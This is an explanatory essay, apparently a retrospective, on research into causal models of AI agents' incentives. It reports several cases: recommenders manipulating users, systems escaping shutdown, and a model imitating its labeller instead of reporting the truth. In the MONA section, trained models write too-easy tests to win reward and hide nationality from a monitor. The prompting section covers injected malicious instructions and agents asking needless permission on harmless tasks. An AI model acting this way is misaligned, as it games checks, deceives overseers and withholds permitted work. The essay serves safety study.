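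Shah argued in the comments that the choice of objective for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, contains perhaps tens of bits of information, while the dataset contains millions. He thought it was probably wrong to conclude that a model trained to predict the next word is trying to predict well, and so would persuade people to become more predictable. In his view, developers could have trained the model to fill in masked words instead and got roughly similar properties, although a theory based on the objective would predict something different.

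Shah did not mention causal influence diagrams, but his doubt applies to them because the utility node usually stands for the training objective. If people read a model's output and then write the text it must predict next, the diagram has a path from the output through those people to the model's accuracy. The diagram therefore permits the incentive that Shah did not expect the model to act on. He acknowledged that the objective could still matter for alignment even if the data had most of the influence. His argument also concerns pretraining, so it is less convincing for systems that developers later train with a reward.

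BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included a 23-minute narration of Everitt and colleagues' post among the audio resources for its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. The narration dates from January 2025, three and a half years after the post. Course organisers evidently considered the post a good introduction, which is a judgement about its clarity more than about the theory's predictions.

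### The sword and the mace

The most detailed criticism came in early 2021, several months before the post. The group had proposed to keep a recommender from changing its users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted from their original opinions. Armstrong and Gorman argued that this remedy can fail even when the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on opinions.

Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. A matchmaking system, of a kind described in a patent, pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buys it. To prevent this, designers could reward the system for the purchases it would predict if the match had not changed how the player ranked the weapons.

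Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, but ranks the two swords differently depending on which one it is. When the original ranking is restored, the system expects the player to buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing by showing the flashy one. The remedy works here only by making the system indifferent, so the system could still choose the flashy sword.

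If the flashy sword were instead an expensive mace, it would still be no better than the longsword, but players would use it differently. Someone who watched a skilled opponent wield it would start to learn how to fight with one, so the match would change the player's knowledge as well as their ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking | Player buys | Does the system see this case? |
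|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Equal | Longsword | Yes |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace is better | Mace | Yes |
| Mace | Mace skills | Equal | Unknown | No |

The redesigned objective depends on the case in the last row, which never occurs. Two explanations fit the cases that do occur. One is that purchases follow the ranking, so the player in the last row would buy the longsword and the remedy would work. The other is that purchases follow knowledge, so the player would buy the mace and the system would keep promoting it as before. Because knowledge has become a proxy for the ranking, the system can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

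More varied data might not help. Armstrong and Gorman imagined a rare player, an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The artist has mace skills and an unchanged ranking, so the system might base its treatment of everyone on the artist. Armstrong and Gorman expected that whenever the two variables share information, either some manipulation would remain or the system's behaviour would become unpredictable.

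None of this refutes the graphical criterion, because its theorems hold for a structural causal influence model, which specifies what the player would buy in every case, including ones that never occur. A real system has to learn that model from data, which it can't do here. Carey and colleagues had warned about proxies, and Armstrong and Gorman showed how one could replace the intended variable without appearing in the diagram. In their first diagram, the player's knowledge was part of the arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase.

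Everitt called it a great critique and agreed that even without a control incentive on a variable, the agent may still affect it as a side effect. He said this was why the group had added "instrumental" to the concept's name. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there".

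Armstrong had the better argument. He had objected that the remedy might fail to stop the manipulation it was designed to stop, and the new name only makes clear that the theory does not cover side effects. Everitt and his co-authors seem to have accepted that these were separate problems, since they listed both in the post as limitations still to be analysed.

Holtman, who had built counterfactual objectives himself, defended the method but thought the example was drawn strangely. It had no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, even though an opponent who stole all of a player's possessions would make the player buy replacements. He was also unsure whether the harm was meant to be the manipulated ranking or the pursuit of purchases itself.

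His solution was to treat knowledge like the ranking, and predict purchases from what the player knew and believed before the match. This partly solves the problem of the missing case, because the original knowledge and the original ranking do occur together. Designers could treat other variables the same way, but each one would leave the system less able to increase purchases. Holtman pointed out that picking opponents at random would be simpler in practice.

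This works only for proxies that the designers have thought of. Holtman preferred to say that the method "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it. He also doubted that a real recommender could easily get the model of original opinions it needs. One user's clicks are too few, so developers would have to pool data from many users, which makes it very difficult to separate what people thought before the recommendations from what they thought afterwards.

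### Christiano's doubts

In spring 2021, also before the post, someone asked Paul Christiano what he thought of several theoretical research programmes, including this one. Christiano had recently left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. He warned that his thoughts were half-baked and that he did not know some of the work well. He thought it was a good idea to analyse the incentives of deployed reinforcement learning systems, and valuable to get reinforcement learning researchers to think about such questions formally. But he was somewhat more excited about Kosoy's learning theory, and he had three doubts about how much the causal approach could add to other safety work.

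Christiano expected most of the systems people want to deploy to have problematic control incentives, so he thought the theory would flag too many systems for developers to use it as a filter. Carey strongly agreed that nobody could remove such incentives from every variable. For particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, he wanted to show how to remove the incentive or prove that this was impossible under realistic assumptions. He argued that even an impossibility proof would be useful, because it could justify spending more on approaches based on learning.

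Christiano also thought that if troublesome incentives are everywhere, researchers need to know much more precisely what they are and how a particular agent responds to them. He thought that once researchers knew this, they might no longer need a general framework. Carey agreed that knowing a decision affects a variable is sometimes not enough. The group had privately discussed more specific statements, such as that a certain decision causes a certain outcome, but he had no worked-out theory to offer.

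Finally, Christiano said that the approach missed too many important incentives to assure safety. In his example, agent A predicts the world, and agent B chooses its actions to get the best predictions from A. Together they have an incentive to manipulate the world. But B's reward is a prediction, which A makes before the world changes, so a diagram of B's decision need not contain a path from its action through the world to its reward. As with the mace, the reward carries information about something without depending on it causally, and the agent acts as if it wanted to control that thing.

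Carey conceded that the existing concepts missed some incentives. The group was beginning to study incentives for side effects and had not decided whether these were less dangerous than control incentives. He thought that analysing diagrams with several agents would deal with A and B, and was "pretty confident" that the group would find a good account.

He also admitted that the group had not worked much on safety in the previous year, partly because projects had to fit into its members' doctorates. The post's safety results are consistent with this, since the reward tampering work began as a preprint in 2019. He said the same constraint would apply in the coming year, but he expected the group to have more time for safety problems because much of the framework was complete.

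Carey's reply also came closer than the post to naming a test for the theory. He wrote that applying causal analysis and its alternatives to a range of safety problems would make clear whether causal analysis captures what matters. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey returned to the question of where such models succeed and fail.

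## Which of the problems left open in 2021 have been solved?

Since 2021, researchers have published results on every direction for further work that Everitt and colleagues listed in their post. The clearest success is a complete test for value of information in diagrams with several decisions, although it covers only agents that remember enough of their past.

### Several decisions and several agents

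A reinforcement learning agent makes many decisions, but the 2021 criteria cover only one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a criterion for soluble diagrams with multiple decisions. Like the minimal reduction for a single decision, it deletes information links that fail the d-separation test. Removing one link can make another useless, so the test is repeated until no more links can be removed. The graph allows an observation to have value of information exactly when its link remains. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved the criterion sound in 2000, and van Merwijk and colleagues proved it complete.

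The proof requires the diagram to be *soluble*, meaning that the agent can find the best policy for each decision without knowing which policies it followed at earlier ones. This is the same condition as Koller and Milch's sufficient recall. An agent that remembers everything always meets it, and some agents that forget things do too.

The result does not cover the value of remembering one's own earlier decisions. Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails twice and wins if the choices match. The test keeps the link from the first choice to the second, but the agent gains nothing from remembering the first choice, because it can plan to choose heads both times.

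For diagrams that are not soluble, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, proved that some conditions of a proposed test are necessary. To prove the rest, they would have to build models in which the agent loses utility if it cannot see a certain variable. This is difficult because an agent can pass hidden information through its own decisions. For example, it can transmit a message combined with a secret bit in one decision and the message alone in the next. If it sees both at a later decision, it can recover the secret by comparing them. Carey left the problem open in his thesis and called this line of work "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety, but he extended the graphical criteria for other incentives to several decisions.

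In 2023, Hammond and colleagues supplied the missing causal interpretation for games with *structural causal games*, which combine Pearl's causal models with diagrams for several players. One can now ask what would happen in the earlier example of the store and the customer if a law fixed the price. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) builds on this framework. A theory of incentives in games is a further step, and it proved relevant to one of Christiano's objections.

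### Fairness, manipulation and shutdown

Carolyn Ashurst, Carey, Silvia Chiappa and Everitt showed in 2022 that a system can have an incentive to make unfair predictions even when the labels it learns from are completely fair.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced the main new safety method, which generalises the idea of rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. The method divides the environment into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate parts.

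To do this, designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and estimate how the delicate state Z would develop under it. They score each candidate action a by

$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

which is the utility if the agent took action a and followed policy π afterwards, but Z developed as it would have under the default. The agent cannot raise this score by changing Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

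In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it can respond to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) but has no incentive to cause them.

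Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and visit more often when they get good recommendations. With the new objective, users' preferences changed more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

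The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to manipulate it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues showed that several older remedies, including decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimisation, are special cases of their method and also assume stability. They had no general way to prove stability, and they connected this problem to Armstrong and Gorman's critique, in which a system could keep manipulating a variable through a proxy.

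Designers also cannot determine the score from experimental data alone when effects last beyond one step, because the score combines one action with the consequences of another. A simulator can supply the score, as it did here, but in the real world designers need further assumptions or an approximation.

Carey and Everitt turned to shutdown in 2023. In their *shutdown games*, an AI system can escape human control by ignoring an instruction to shut down, by influencing whether the overseer gives one, or by leaving copies of itself running afterwards. They proved that the system will not harm the overseer if three conditions hold:

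- **Obedience:** The system shuts down when the overseer tells it to.
- **Caution:** Shutting down does not itself leave the overseer worse off, for example because of something the system left running.
- **Vigilance:** The overseer gives the instruction whenever it is needed.

Vigilance is the hardest condition to guarantee, because the overseer may depend on the system for information. Carey's thesis identifies the open problem of giving the system an incentive to tell the overseer everything they need to know.

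### Side effects

The 2021 theory had no concept for influence that does not help the agent. Carey's thesis added the *impact incentive*, which concerns how a variable differs between the agent's policy and an alternative policy, whether or not the difference increases utility. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, it therefore does not require a path from the variable to a utility node.

In the recommendation simulation, the path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive on preferences, but accurate recommendations still change them. The concept of an impact incentive can describe this remaining influence. It fills the gap in vocabulary that Everitt acknowledged in his exchange with Armstrong, but designers still need another way to determine which side effects are harmful and how to prevent them.

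### What counts as an agent?

Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram must decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes identifying them by experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It steps left or right, may slip, and may find cheese. The diagram has one node for its step, one for its resulting position and one for whether it gets the cheese. They add a second node for each of these, called its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. An experimenter changes either the ice or the cheese's usual location, holds the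 other fixed and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. The mouse adapts to both, so it is an agent. A rock that slows the water in a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

A second experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, yet the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. Getting the cheese is therefore the utility, and the mouse's step is the decision.

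An analysis by Kenton and colleagues explains Christiano's example of a predictor and an actor that together manipulate the world. In the similar system they analyse, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor chooses the action with the best prediction. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the path from prediction to utility does not pass through the world. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent therefore wrongly shows no incentive to influence the world. The experiments show that the actor is an agent too. However, the 2021 concept of an instrumental control incentive does not apply to two agents, and Kenton and colleagues said that a concept that does would still have to be developed. They had found the modelling mistake, but did not yet have the account that Carey had confidently expected.

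Carey himself doubted that the definition gave a full procedure for identifying agents. He commented on the post that one must first know which variables count as policies, and asked whether a spinal reflex was one. Everitt replied that in a repeated game, the ordinary variables determine which variables are policies. He added that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, which would have produced a different reflex in a different world. He thought the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant".

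Carey's objection still applies to physical systems, where nobody supplies the variables in advance. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a node is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Their definition specifies what the nodes mean once the modeller has chosen the variables.

### Why few experiments followed

In his 2024 thesis, Carey judged that the research had made safety problems clearer but had only partly succeeded in helping people design safe systems. Only a handful of later papers had used the incentive concepts in practical experiments.

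One problem is that designers often lack the causal knowledge they need. To apply a path-specific objective to a real recommender, they must know either how the system models its own influence on users or how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most advanced systems do not use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive.

Another limitation is that the graphical criteria show whether an incentive can be present, but not how strong it is. His shutdown research had made this more pressing, because safety in shutdown problems depends on exactly how one variable responds to another.

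The definitions also compare situations that cannot occur together, as in the earlier case of a user who sees panda posts but holds the opinions that cat posts would have produced. Nobody can observe such a user. This matters little when the graph alone rules out an incentive, but otherwise researchers cannot measure the incentive's strength without further assumptions. Carey suggested either making those assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test.

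He advised starting from a safety problem, such as how to keep a system under control, and using incentive concepts where they help. He preferred this to developing new concepts and then looking for applications.

### From diagrams to behaviour

Researchers might get around the shortage of causal knowledge if capable agents already contain that knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that acts optimally however its environment changes must have learned the environment's causal structure. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan took this result as a sign that some causal tools will probably apply to any sufficiently powerful agent.

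Carey was more cautious because real systems cannot adapt to every change, so the theorem does not guarantee that they have a full causal model. Even if a system has one, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read it. The theorem also covers only what would happen after an intervention, not the comparisons between incompatible situations that the incentive definitions require.

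*General agents contain world models* (2025), a later paper by Richens, Everitt and others, makes weaker assumptions about the agent. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 theorem proves that generally competent agents must learn world models, and that researchers can identify these models from the agents' behaviour without assuming strong rationality.

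An agent's choices can reveal its model. In an invented example, a robot slips on 30% of its steps. Before it takes ten steps, someone offers it a reward for correctly betting whether it will slip more than k times or at most k times. If the robot knows this rate, it bets on "more than k" when k is 2 or less, and on "at most k" when k is 3 or more. An observer who cannot look inside the robot can therefore estimate how often it expects to slip from the value of k at which its bet changes.

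Behaviour reveals less about what an agent is trying to do. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, used causal influence diagrams to study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check.

In one of their examples, a system learns to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The system could learn to judge whether the code is correct, or to predict the engineer's label. Both give the same answers in training, but they differ later on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

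Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method has no preference between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer. This holds even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training, as long as they would make some outside training. If the engineer does make mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, every optimal agent imitates the engineer.

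The first theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but does not establish how likely it is, and a real training method may favour one kind of agent over another. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability tools. They assume that developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, which may make the problem easier than it is in practice.

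DeepMind's own accounts show that the research changed direction. In 2024, Shah and colleagues described a long-running effort to understand how causal incentives can help in designing safe systems. This effort was not one of the team's three "big bets". In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar described the aim of the causal research as finding the limits of what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Their section on this research mentions neither incentives nor influence diagrams. They wrote that the researchers are also developing tests of how goal-directed language models are, but gave no results. They added that the researchers hope to build a general theory of "behavioural interpretability" and practical tools for AI agents.

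### Training and prompting language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the incentive analysis to language models in MONA, a Google DeepMind training method designed to stop agents from learning plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what actually happens next.

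The MONA paper uses causal influence diagrams and the 2021 criterion to show how MONA changes an agent's incentives. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. MONA removes this incentive beyond the current step, though the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that the 2021 recommender remedy can be seen as a special case of MONA.

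In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision by design, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, but the MONA model did not. When the researchers based the approval used to train the MONA model on the decisions of a separate, frozen model, the hidden signals returned. This fits the causal analysis, because the approval now depended on the consequences of the summary.

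These experiments are closer to real systems than the grids of 2021, but they support the training method more than the diagrams. The diagram made the argument precise and led to a short proof. Christiano proposed the basic idea of training on approval instead of outcomes in 2014. MONA also cannot prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it may stop agents from finding good strategies that overseers don't understand. Its developers do not recommend it for current systems.

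Researchers outside the original group have adapted the models for other purposes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models so that economists can build large models from smaller parts, for example to study how people save. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the 2021 theory descriptive and proposes instead to build incentives into personal AI agents and measure whether those incentives change behaviour.

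The most direct practical use is *causal influence prompting*, in which a language model draws a diagram of its own task. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), models build these diagrams with functions based on PyCID. The model names its possible actions, the relevant circumstances, and outcomes such as "task completed" or "privacy violation". A program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles. It then goes into the model's prompt as text, and the model can update it after each action.

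In 4,050 tests of risky code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% of the time with the diagram and 30.8% with an existing safety prompt. It carried out the harmful action in 41.8% of tests with the diagram, down from 54.2%. It refused 80% of high-risk mobile phone tasks with the diagram, about three times as many as with the existing prompt. In ten other phone tasks, a message or post contained malicious instructions. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with the diagram and one without it.

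Updating the diagram mattered most on the phone, where risks often appeared only after the task had begun. These figures are for GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Refusals, fixed diagram | Refusals, updated diagram | Cost per action, fixed | Cost per action, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 37.1% | 80.0% | $0.010 | $0.027 |
| Risky code | 46.4% | 46.9% | $0.005 | $0.010 |
| Openly harmful requests | 85.2% | 86.9% | $0.005 | $0.011 |

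The method made each action about three times as expensive as with the other prompts. Models also became more cautious on some harmless tasks, for example asking for permission before reading a text message that the user had told them to search. A model that mistakes a malicious instruction for a legitimate one may add it to its diagram. Hahm and colleagues observed this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B.

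The results show that the whole procedure helps, but it is unclear whether the causal graph is the reason, because the main experiments do not compare the procedure with a model that keeps an equally detailed list of risks without arrows. The method also does not use the theorems about incentives. The model treats the diagram as a description of possible consequences, and nobody checks whether its arrows are correct.
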